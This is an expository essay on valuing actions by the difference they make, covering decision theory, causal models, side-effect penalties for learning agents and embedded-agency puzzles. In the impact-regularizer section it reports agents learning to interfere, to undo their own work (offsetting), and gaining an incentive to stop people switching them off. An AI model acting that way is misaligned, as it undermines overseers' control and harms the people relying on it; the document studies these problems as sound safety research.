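# Valuing an action by the difference it makes: definitions, features and computational cost

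## What does it mean to value an action by the difference it makes?

To value an action by the difference it makes, an agent predicts the future in which it acts and the future in which it does not, and scores the action only by the difference between them. The usual approach in decision theory instead scores each action by the whole future that would follow from it. The two scores lead to the same choice for many decisions, but not for all. Versions of the difference-based approach appear in moral philosophy, medical statistics and research on learning agents.

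### One decision, valued twice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. With the umbrella the walker stays dry but has something to lug around, an outcome worth 5 in any weather. Without it the walker either gets wet, which is worth 0, or walks dry and unburdened, which is worth 10. These numbers are utilities, and they measure how strongly the walker prefers one outcome to another. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

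EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o, and Pₐ(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does a. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

To value the same action by its difference, the walker needs a baseline, a future to compare the others with. Let it be the walk without the umbrella, and write b for that option. The counterfactual difference is then

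Δ(a) = EU(a) − EU(b)

Taking the umbrella scores 5 − 4 = 1 and leaving it scores 0, so the walker still takes it. The 1 can also be calculated from the states of the world, which are the things outside the walker's control, in this case the weather. Taking the umbrella gains 5 in rain and loses 5 in dry weather. Weighting these statewise differences by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 3 − 2 = 1.

The baseline is usually what would happen if the agent did nothing, including what other people would do. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) imagine two passers-by, Abdullah and Jacinta, at a pond where a child is drowning and only one rescuer has room to work. Abdullah is the better rescuer, but Jacinta wants the rescue to be hers and jumps in first. She may well pull the child out, but Abdullah would have done it more safely if she had stood still, so the difference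 she makes by jumping in is negative. Only the outcomes are compared, so Jacinta's personal part in the rescue doesn't count.

### Predicting the two futures

Both calculations need a world model, the agent's internal description of how the world works. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, even if it doesn't reproduce every detail of reality. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it more strictly, as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability of each next state given the present state and the agent's action. The walker's world model would include the probability that a dry person without an umbrella is wet ten minutes later.

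A structural causal model is a more explicit description. It is a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes, with all chance placed in background variables. *Causal Models* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives one for a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and meat on the grill cooks to the level of the flame. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the meat cooks to level 3, which is well done.

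An intervention sets one variable from outside. We represent it by replacing that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. If somebody forces the flame to 1, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays at 3, because changing a variable alters its effects but not its causes. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, uses this replacement to define "Y would be y had X been x", and writes expected utility as an average over the outcomes that the altered model produces.

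Treating an action as an intervention can change its value a great deal. Another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concerns Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana, and it separately makes her likely to get a migraine. A banana has a utility of 1 for her and a migraine has a utility of −20. Under evidential decision theory, she treats eating the banana as evidence about her condition. Her expected utility is then about −12 if she eats it and −2.4 if she doesn't, so eating it seems to make her almost 10 worse off. Under causal decision theory, she treats eating the banana as an intervention, so whether she eats it no longer depends on the deficiency. Her migraine risk is then 26 per cent either way, and her expected utility is −4.2 if she eats the banana and −5.2 if she doesn't, a difference equal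 to the utility of the banana itself. Defenders of the evidential view can answer that an agent who knows she is intervening will not treat her own choice as evidence of a deficiency, so the two calculations will agree.

Statisticians often describe the same comparison with potential outcomes, the results that one individual would have under each possible treatment. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) give the example of a physician choosing between an experimental drug and the standard one. Y(1) is the patient's survival under the experimental drug and Y(0) is survival under the standard one, with 1 for life and 0 for death. The experimental drug saves a patient for whom Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, but the physician can observe only one of these two values for any patient.

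An agent's model and utilities need not be arbitrary. Halpern and Piermont (2024) proved that if a person's preferences over interventions obey certain axioms, an observer can use those preferences to recover a causal model, a probability for the background factors and a utility for the outcomes.

### "If I do this" and "had I done that"

The word "counterfactual" covers two questions that require different amounts of knowledge. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) distinguish them using the example of Juanita, a patient who is considering the drug Lipitor but worries that it causes diabetes. To decide, she needs forecasts of her diabetes risk with and without the drug. Data on people like her can supply both forecasts, as long as those who took the drug did not differ from the rest in other ways that matter. Dawid calls this "hypothetical forecasting" in *A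 Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023).

Now suppose that Juanita took the drug for three years, developed diabetes, and wants to know whether the drug caused it. She is asking what would have happened to her, with her particular body, if she had not taken it. This is not a forecast, since she already knows what she took and what happened. Pearl answers such questions by first using the known facts to update the probabilities of the background variables, then changing the model so that she does not take the drug, and finally computing the outcome.

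Without a complete model, even unlimited data may not settle how likely it is that an outcome would have been different without the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ted was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Among people like him, 11 per cent of those exposed develop the disease, against 6 per cent of the unexposed. Perhaps 6 per cent get cancer regardless and another 5 per cent get it only if exposed. The chance that Ted would have stayed healthy without exposure is then 5 in 11, or about 45 per cent. But the same data also fit a population in which 11 per cent get cancer only if exposed and 6 per cent only if *not* exposed, in which case the chance is 100 per cent. The forecast difference is 5 percentage points in both populations.

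An agent that ranks its options by expected difference therefore needs only the two forecasts. Pearl would still call these forecasts "prospective" counterfactuals, while Dawid reserves the word "counterfactual" for questions like Ted's. For the purpose of choosing an option, they disagree only about vocabulary.

### Why a fixed baseline cancels

Let B be the expected utility of the baseline, a finite number that is the same for every option, and let Δ(a) = EU(a) − B. Then for any two options a and a′:

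Δ(a) − Δ(a′) = [EU(a) − B] − [EU(a′) − B] = EU(a) − EU(a′)

So Δ(a) is greater than Δ(a′) exactly when EU(a) is greater than EU(a′).

Any future can supply B without changing the ranking of the options, even an implausible one such as the walker staying in bed all year. An agent may also measure every option against whichever option turns out best in each state, as simple theories of regret do. Robert (2023) notes in *Expected comparative utility theory* that the ranking still matches expected utility. This assumes that the agent's choice does not change the probabilities of the states. If it does, the average value of the benchmark differs between options and no longer cancels.

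The proof fails in four situations.

The first possibility is that the baseline varies with the option. Robert proposes comparing each option with the best *alternative to it* in each state. In his example, Alice is going for a walk, with even odds of sun and rain, and has five ways to dress, all with an expected utility of 6. A poncho with boots is worth 2 in sun and 10 in rain. An umbrella with running shoes is worth 6 in both. The poncho is the best choice in rain, so Robert compares it there with the runner-up, worth 8, and it scores +2. In sun it falls 8 short of the best option, so its average is −3. The umbrella and running shoes fall 4 short in both states and score −4. Robert accepts that Alice should dress either fully for sun or fully for rain, and concludes that expected utility theory is false. A sceptic will reply that these extreme options win only because they face a weaker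 comparison in the state where they are best. With only two options, Robert's rule and expected utility always agree.

The result also fails if we apply a nonlinear function to the difference before averaging it. Suppose the umbrella's owner counts losses relative to the baseline double. Taking the umbrella now scores 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 and leaving it scores 0, so the owner leaves it at home even though taking it has higher expected utility. If we instead apply any increasing function to the value of each whole future, then subtract and average, the proof still holds for the transformed values. Greaves and colleagues argue similarly about altruism that maximising the expected difference is harmless when choosing among options, whereas aversion to risk in the difference can lead an agent to choose against the good it means to promote.

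Infinite totals raise a different problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts infinite value among the four major challenges to expected utility. In the St Petersburg game, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. A second game that pays one unit more in every case is better, but its expected prize is also infinite, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory, which Robert summarises, subtracts the first game's prize from the second's in each state and then averages the differences. The average is 1, so the theory ranks the second game higher, which comparing the expected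 prizes could not do.

Finally, the baseline cancels only when comparing options within one decision. Greaves and colleagues describe Jon, who can join the rescue after a landslide. If the disaster is severe, Jon's help saves 6 more people and 14 still die. If it is mild, his help saves 2 more and 1 still dies. Helping is right in both cases. But if Jon compares the sizes of the differences, he will hope for the severe disaster, in which 13 more people die. The differences of 6 and 2 are measured from different baselines, 20 deaths and 3 deaths, so Jon can't use them to judge which situation is better.

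### Two reasons to use the difference

One reason to value an action by the difference it makes is that doing so can take less computation. If every outcome of the umbrella decision also includes the value of the rest of the walker's life, an amount L that nobody can calculate, the expected utilities become L + 5 and L + 4. Both are unknown, but their difference is still 1. An agent that could leave L unevaluated, a practice called lazy comparison, would choose as well as one that had computed everything. Designers of teams of learning agents use a related device, the difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score with one member's contribution removed or replaced.

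The other reason is that the agent may care about the difference itself. A physician who thinks it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let the patient die on the old one has a counterfactual utility, meaning that the value of what happened depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. Donors commonly say they want to make a difference, but Greaves and colleagues suspect that most of them really want the world to be better and think the two wishes are equivalent.

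The standard for judging a definition depends on which of these motives the agent has. If the agent computes differences only to save effort, any departure from the expected-utility ranking is an error. If it cares about the difference itself, it may want that departure, and the question becomes whether the difference is reasonable to care about.

### What a proposal has to specify

Suppose Jon wants to work out how much good he would do at the landslide. He must pick a baseline, say the rescue as it would run with him at home. He must also pick the features that matter, a feature being a quantity computed from a future, such as the number of townspeople alive next week. With F(a) for the future under action a, φ for the list of features and u for the utility he attaches to them, the general formula is

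Δ(a) = E[u(φ(F(a)))] − E[u(φ(F(b)))]

where E is the average over everything he is uncertain about. What remains is a method of computation. Jon could simulate the entire rescue twice, or look only at the houses he could reach himself, which is much quicker but goes wrong if his arrival frees another rescuer to work elsewhere. The choice of features carries a risk of its own: if his list leaves out injuries to rescuers, no amount of computation will put them back.

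## Which future counts as the one without the action?

Jon, the volunteer at the landslide, used as his baseline how the rescue would have gone if he had stayed at home. He could also have used the town as it stood when he arrived, or the rescue with a neighbour in his place. If he only wants to rank his options within one decision, any fixed baseline will do, because he subtracts the same value from each option. The choice of baseline matters when he wants to know how much good he did, and when designers penalise learning agents for changing the world.

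Such penalties are meant to prevent side effects. A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room also wants it to spare the vase in its path, but can't list everything the robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore give the agent this reward at each step:

r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the present state deviates from a baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Since d is never negative, the agent earns nothing extra for leaving the world better than the baseline. The penalty is a nonlinear function of the difference, so the proof that a fixed baseline cancels doesn't apply.

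### Five baselines for one vase

Suppose a vase is riding a conveyor belt towards a drop. The vase is worth 10 intact and 0 broken. A robot can lift it onto a shelf or wait. If the robot lifts the vase, it must then decide whether to leave it on the shelf or put it back on the belt. The robot does nothing more after the option being considered.

Let s₀ be the starting state and sₜ the state at step t. The candidate baselines are:

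- **Starting state:** s₀, at every later time.
- **Never acted:** the state that t idle steps produce from s₀.
- **Inaction from this step:** the states that idle steps produce from sₜ, where the robot is now.
- **Default action:** the states that follow from sₜ if the robot obeys a rule written in advance, here "put breakable things on the shelf".
- **Average of the alternatives:** the mean expected utility of the robot's other options.

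The first three definitions follow Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*. Subtracting each baseline from the value of each option gives these scores:

| Baseline | Lift | Wait | Then leave on shelf | Then put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Never acted | +10 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Inaction from this step | +10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Default action | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
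| Average of the alternatives | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 |

In every row, lifting scores higher than waiting, and leaving the vase on the shelf scores higher than putting it back. The credit and blame differ between rows. A robot that waits while the vase breaks counts as doing 10 units of harm under three of the baselines and none under the other two.

### The starting state and changes the agent did not cause

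Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant. A belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner, who will eat it if it arrives. The robot's only task is to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the diner has eaten, nothing can restore the starting state, so a robot that is penalised for departing from that state does better if it takes the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

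On the performance scale, 1 was the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. Two measures of deviation that track how many possibilities remain open scored 0 with the starting state as baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. A cruder measure, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state, produced no interference even with the starting state as baseline. The robot couldn't get back whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect the robot's choices.

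Comparing a person's state before and after an action also misleads in philosophical debates about harm. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* describes a patient whose treatment slows a worsening disease. The patient is worse off afterwards than before, yet the treatment helped. Counting only the changes that the agent caused doesn't fix the comparison. In another of Immerman's examples, somebody pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car. The push skins the pedestrian's knee, leaving the pedestrian worse off than a moment earlier, but it was still a benefit. We can see why only by asking what would have happened without the push.

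### The world in which the agent never acted

In the world where the robot never acted, the diner also eats the sushi, so a robot with this baseline has no reason to interfere. But the baseline can give the robot a reason to undo its own work once it has finished. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, the robot gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the robot is penalized for it at every remaining step. The robot can keep the 50 and avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which is called offsetting. Several versions of the penalty scored 0 because of offsetting, while a robot with no penalty scored 0.98.

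Offsetting results partly from how deviation is measured. Versions that penalized only irreversible losses produced no offsetting, because lifting the vase was reversible and so incurred no penalty. An agent that used signed differences in value wouldn't offset either, since in the table, putting the vase back scores 10 less than leaving it on the shelf.

Some offsetting is useful. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe a robot that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house, so the robot should undo its own action and close the door. They propose keeping the never-acted baseline and rewarding the robot in every state where its task is complete. A robot would then lose reward for putting the vase back on the belt but not for closing the door.

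*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the robot ignore harms that come with the completed task. Many tasks have no final state to reward. A robot that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. The paper concludes that offsetting remains an unsolved problem. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the robot compares futures only over a limited window. It would then clean up its recent disturbances but leave old changes alone, since people may have made plans that depend on them.

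### Inaction from this step on

If the baseline starts from the present state, a robot that has already lifted the vase compares its options with a future in which the vase stays on the shelf, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. Every version of the penalty with this baseline did well in Krakovna and colleagues' vase test.

Comparing the two futures only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, the baseline already includes the breakage. One remedy is to extend both futures, predicting what would happen if the robot dropped the vase and then stayed idle, and what would happen if it stayed idle instead of dropping it. The robot is then penalized for the breakage when it lets go.

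This repair gives the robot no reason to close the front door behind it. The robot receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. Once it is outside, the default future already contains a broken vase, so walking away adds no penalty. The 2020 paper recommends the never-acted baseline for this reason.

Signed differences would solve the problem in a different way. In a deterministic world, let Wₜ be the value of the future in which the robot acts as it did up to step t and then does nothing. Its score for step t is Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁. Over n steps the intermediate terms cancel:

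(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (Wₙ − Wₙ₋₁) = Wₙ − W₀

The signed differences add up to exactly the difference from the world in which the robot never acted. The two baselines only divide this total differently among the steps. Opening the door scores −10 and closing it scores +10, so the robot has no reason to leave it open. A penalty that never gives credit counts the −10 but not the +10. But signed differences require the designer to specify what an intact vase is worth, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

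A more serious weakness is that inaction can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee over the seats is no worse than this baseline, so the agent is not penalized for it. Lindner and colleagues add that the never-acted baseline fails in the same way if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

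### A specified default, or an average

A designer can replace inaction with a better default, such as following the road. Designers of teams of learning agents do something similar when they set one agent's action to a preset value. But following the road makes sense only for a driver, and Krakovna and colleagues note that it is hard to specify a default that doesn't depend on the task. Lindner and colleagues propose having experts write a safe policy, which takes time and isn't always feasible.

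The two groups also want different things from a baseline. Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe way to behave, while Krakovna and colleagues (2020) want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent isn't responsible for bad outcomes that would have happened anyway. In the car example, the default is a crash, but nobody would judge a driver by comparison with a crash.

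The average of the alternatives requires no default at all. With n options, the score works out as

Δ(a) = n/(n − 1) × [EU(a) − mean EU of all n options]

so it ranks the options exactly as expected utility does, even though the baseline varies with the option. The size of the score means little, however. Suppose the robot could also hurl the vase at a diner, with a value of −30. Waiting now scores 0 − (10 − 30)/2 = +10. The robot gets credit for letting the vase break, only because it could have done something worse.

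Weighting the alternatives by how often the agent picks them can rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 0, and the agent picks them 10, 80 and 10 per cent of the time. The alternatives to the best option average 8, so it scores 2. The alternatives to the second-best average 5, so it scores 4 and ranks first. If the average includes the option under evaluation, the baseline is 8.2 for all three and the ranking is correct.

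### Is "doing nothing" well defined?

In everyday speech, "without the action" often means what the agent would have done instead, which may be very different from doing nothing. Immerman discusses a man who chokes a philosopher in a fit of anger. The man has learned techniques for controlling his temper, and without them he would have dismembered the philosopher. The choking left the philosopher better off than dismemberment would have, but it clearly harmed him. Immerman concludes that a baseline for harm should be neutral. He considers one in which the agent does only what morality requires, but defends a simpler one in which the agent does nothing to the victim.

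It isn't clear what counts as doing nothing, though. For a robot it might mean sending no commands to the motors, or never having been switched on. Lindner and colleagues point out that these differ, since a machine can influence its surroundings just by being present. Greaves and colleagues assume a "do nothing" baseline only for the sake of argument. If no coherent version of it exists, or if it can't have moral significance, they count that against any preference that depends on it.

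They also consider the difference an agent makes by doing A *rather than* B, which needs no privileged baseline. They set this aside because people who want to make a difference don't seem to mean it, and because it leads to cyclic preferences if the agent is risk-averse about the difference. Comparing options by expected difference never produces cycles, so doubt about what counts as "doing nothing" affects claims about how much good an action did but not how the options rank.

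### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

Even if everyone agrees on the baseline action, there may be no single future that would have followed it. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2024) raises this point against the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. If you help an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub, the visit to the pub never happens, so it has no consequences. We have to compare the actual consequences of helping with those the visit *would* have had.

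Hájek doubts that there are any facts about what would have happened over the long run without the action. Suppose that somebody would have tossed a coin after you reached the pub. If the toss is a matter of chance, neither "the coin would have landed heads" nor "the coin would have landed tails" is true. Hájek regards both statements as false, while on Robert Stalnaker's rival account they are indeterminate. Much of the future depends on chance in the same way, including which sperm fertilises which egg.

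Determinism doesn't remove the difficulty, because "going to the pub" doesn't specify the millisecond at which you arrive, and tiny changes can affect who is later born. We could add the exact millisecond to the description, but you can't control your arrival that precisely. Hájek calls this clumsiness, and it would remain a problem even if God told you which millisecond was best. Even an exact description of your movements doesn't specify the state of the rest of the world, on which the future also depends.

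A defender can reply that we hold fixed whatever the action doesn't influence. For example, if you turn down a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, it seems right that you would have won if you had taken it. Hájek answers that every movement slightly disturbs the electromagnetic field, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of light, so strictly speaking very little is independent of what you do. Other philosophers hold that there are basic facts about what would have happened under every supposition. Hájek objects that this requires infinitely many facts, and that nothing in the ordinary world makes them true.

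Hájek's own repair is to use probabilities. Each possible outcome would have a certain chance if you went to the pub, and this is true even if you don't go. Suppose a psychopath connects a doomsday device to a coin toss. It isn't true that billions of people would die, but they would have a one-in-two chance of dying, which explains why the act is wrong. Small changes in your arrival time hardly affect such chances, so clumsiness matters much less. Hájek thinks the repair also eases the problem of cluelessness, our inability to foresee most effects of what we do.

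The counterfactual difference EU(a) − EU(b) is already in this form, so it avoids Hájek's criticism. It is harder to say how much difference an action made on one particular occasion. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a robot standing idle in a room when a human walks in and, 10 per cent of the time, knocks over a vase. They want the robot to leave the human alone on those occasions and to keep the vase safe on the others. To do this, the robot would have to compare its action with inaction under the same chance events, rather than with an average over all the possible ones. A simulator can reuse the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to do this outside a simulation. If Hájek is right, there may be no fact outside a simulation about what would have happened without the action.

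### The five-and-ten problem

So far we have treated the agent as separate from the world it models. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) study agents that are part of that world and can reason about themselves. Such an agent may know its own program well enough to know what it will do, which makes the other options hard to evaluate. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome given an action divides by the probability of the action, so it gives 0/0 if the agent is certain that it won't take the action.

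Trying to get around this with logical proof can lead to a worse result. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants only money can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. It knows its own program and knows that it will receive whatever it takes. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

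Let P be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. A long enough search will find it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program will then take 5.
3. The world will pay 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take 10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows it, so the second half of P is true as well.
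5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

The agent can prove step 5 because it knows both programs. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and an agent that searches long enough will find it and take the 5 dollars.

The proof contains no error. "If I take 10, I get 0" is true as a statement of logic simply because the agent never takes 10. But the agent needed to know what it would get by taking the 10-dollar bill, and the statement is wrong about that. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious counterfactual. More thought doesn't help, because the agent's own choice makes the statement true.

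Changing how the agent searches for proofs only partly solves the problem. An agent that tries short proofs first, and acts on the first one it finds about what each option yields, takes the 10 in this simple world. But if the world's program is replaced with a more complicated one that yields the same amounts, the spurious proof may be shorter.

A little uncertainty about its own action isn't enough for the agent either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it assumes its circuits would be damaged if it did. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally, at times it can't predict, gives it real experience. But an unpredictable action may have different effects from a habitual one. For example, a job applicant who steals once at random might get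 away with it, but an interviewer who can read character won't hire an applicant who is disposed to steal.

### Cutting the arrow into the action

We can avoid the spurious proof by treating the action as an intervention in a structural causal model. The model has one equation for the action, A = the output of the agent's program, and one for the payment, U = A. To evaluate taking the 10, we delete the first equation and set A to 10. The second equation then gives U = 10. Setting A to 5 instead gives U = 5, so taking the 10 is better by 5. Because we deleted the equation for A, "A = 10" no longer contradicts anything in the model, so nothing follows from it vacuously.

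Other repairs do much the same thing. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, a forum post by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), one reader suggests that the agent keep an infinitesimal probability of taking each action. Garrabrant replies that private randomness which affects nothing else in the world amounts to giving the agent a causal counterfactual. The "chicken rule" instead makes the agent take a different action whenever it proves that it will take a particular one. A sound proof system can't prove anything false, so the agent never proves what it will do, and step 2 of the argument fails. Given enough time, the agent will then prove the correct payment for each bill.

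Cutting the arrow can lead to a worse choice when something else in the world depends on the same reasoning. Garrabrant's example adds a twin with identical code, who faces the same two bills, and a checker that pays both of them nothing if their choices differ. The agent's model gains a second equation for the twin's choice, B = the output of the same program. If we cut only the arrow into A, B stays as it was. If the agent believes the twin takes 10 with probability q, taking 10 is worth 10q and taking 5 is worth 5(1 − q), so the agent takes 10 only if q is more than one third. If both twins expect 5, both take 5, and their expectations are correct. If we instead set the output of the shared program, both choices change together, so taking 10 is worth 10 and taking 5 is worth 5.

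In Newcomb's problem, different choices of the future without the action can give differences with opposite signs. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes a player who will receive a closed box and may also take an open one containing $1,000. Yesterday an oracle predicted the player's choice. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the oracle predicted that the player would leave the open box, and nothing otherwise. The player is 99 per cent confident that the prediction is correct.

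If the player treats each choice as evidence about the closed box, leaving the open box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking it has one of $11,000, so taking it makes a difference of −$979,000. If the player cuts the arrow into the choice, the contents of the closed box stay the same whatever the player does, so the difference is +$1,000. Defenders of the second calculation argue that a player who could see into the closed box would take the open one too, whatever was inside. But that argument also holds the prediction fixed, and the dispute is about whether to do that.

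Kment accepts the causal answer in some cases of this type but not all, because of a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. An agent who is certain that determinism is true can raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world and the laws of nature guarantee that she keeps it down. Raising her arm pays $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Keeping it down pays $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. She can't influence P, and if we hold it fixed, raising her arm is better by $9 either way. But P must be false if she raises her arm, so she would lose $1, and true if she keeps it down, so she would win $1. The causal calculation gives raising her arm a $9 advantage only by including combinations of act and past that she knows to be impossible.

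### Proposals for counterfactuals about one's own decision

Kment proposes evaluating each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect. An agent who thinks those facts already determine her action should use the evidential calculation, and one who thinks they don't should use the causal one. An agent who is unsure should take a weighted average of the two. This method gives the answer most people want in Ahmed's bet, but Kment has to restrict the principle that an option is better if it does better in every state.

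Updateless decision theory evaluates whole patterns of response. The agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to before learning the facts. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she always shows low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she hides one. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half every time and she loses 25 cents. Once Alice has seen a low card, she would lose less by showing it, but an updateless Alice keeps it hidden. The theory assumes that the earlier self could foresee every situation, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an agent smaller than its world can do this.

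In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) tries to make these ideas precise by writing both evidential and causal decision theory in structural equations, with added variables for the agent's own model of the world and the theory it follows. Sjölander then proposes *personal decision theory*, in which agents maximise their estimate of their own counterfactual utility rather than the population average. For example, someone deciding whether to smoke would consider how much they themselves enjoy it. Sjölander compares the theories by imagining each one imposed on everybody and measuring the result, and shows that the personal theory does best under certain assumptions.

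*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment and stands outside the one it acts on. The paper studies variants in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its observations. Earlier writers had usually assumed that this direct approach fails, but had not proved it.

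In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent that considers an action it is certain it won't take infers that it must be in a different universe from the one it believed in, and works out what the other agents would do there. The paper defines an *embedded equilibrium* as one where every agent's policy is a best response by this standard. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the players' policies may be linked, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium even if they play only once, because a player who imagines defecting must also imagine a different partner. A player who instead cuts the arrow into the action leaves the partner's move unchanged, and so defects.

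## When does ranking by expected difference depart from expected utility?

In the umbrella example, subtracting one expected utility from the other gave the same answer as averaging the statewise differences. The two methods agree for any two options with finite expectations. When the totals are infinite, averaging the differences may give an answer even though subtracting the expected utilities does not. With three or more options, the ranking can change if the agent subtracts a different benchmark from each option.

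### Two options and their correlation

Let X be the utility of option a and Y the utility of option b. Let p(x, y) be the probability of a state in which a yields x and b yields y. The expected statewise difference is

Σ p(x, y) × (x − y) = Σ p(x, y) × x − Σ p(x, y) × y = E[X] − E[Y]

In the sum containing x, adding up over y leaves only the overall probability of x, so how the values of x and y are paired no longer matters. The same happens in the other sum. Tel Aviv University's *Mathematical expectation* (2006) includes this property, linearity, among the basic facts about averages.

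Suppose a pays 10 or 0 with even odds, and b pays 6 or 2 with even odds. Their averages are 5 and 4. The payoffs can line up in several ways:

| How the payoffs line up | Possible differences | Expected difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high in the same state | +4, −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Independent | +8, +4, −2, −6 | 1 | 5.4 |
| One high when the other is low | +8, −6 | 1 | 7 |

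Correlation changes how widely the difference varies, but not which option has the higher expected utility. The variation matters to an agent that dislikes uncertainty about its own impact. It also matters to anyone who estimates the difference by simulation, who can take advantage of the correlation by using common random numbers.

The calculation assumes that the agent's choice doesn't change the probability of any state. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* describes a bet on a fair coin that your friend Smith is about to toss. You can stake 1 or 2, and you win your stake on tails and lose it on heads. If you stake 2, Smith hears of it and switches to a coin that lands tails two times in three. The big bet is worth 2/3 on average and the small one 0, so the correct difference is 2/3. But the big bet pays 1 more than the small one on tails and 1 less on heads, so the expected difference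 comes out as 0 using the fair coin's probabilities and 1/3 using the biased coin's. A causal decision theorist can avoid the problem by using states that the bet doesn't influence, such as how each of the two coins would land if Smith tossed it.

### When both totals are infinite

In the St Petersburg game, a first head on toss n pays 2ⁿ units of utility. Colyvan's Petrograd game is the one that pays one unit more in every state. Both expectations are infinite, so we can't subtract one from the other, but averaging the statewise differences gives

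½ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 1 + … = 1

The two methods differ even when the St Petersburg game is compared with itself. The difference is 0 in every state, so the expected difference is 0, but the difference of the expectations is undefined, as the University of Toronto's *Probability and Stochastic Processes I* states.

Colyvan's relative expectation theory takes the statewise calculation as the rule for choosing. For options a and b,

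REU(a, b) = Σ p(s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)]

where s runs over the states, and the agent should choose a over b if the sum is positive. We might think that a simpler principle would do, namely that an option is better if it pays more in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* has a counterexample in which the Petrograd game pays one unit *less* than the St Petersburg game if the first head comes on toss 100. It no longer wins in every state, but the average difference is only very slightly below 1, so Colyvan's theory still ranks it higher.

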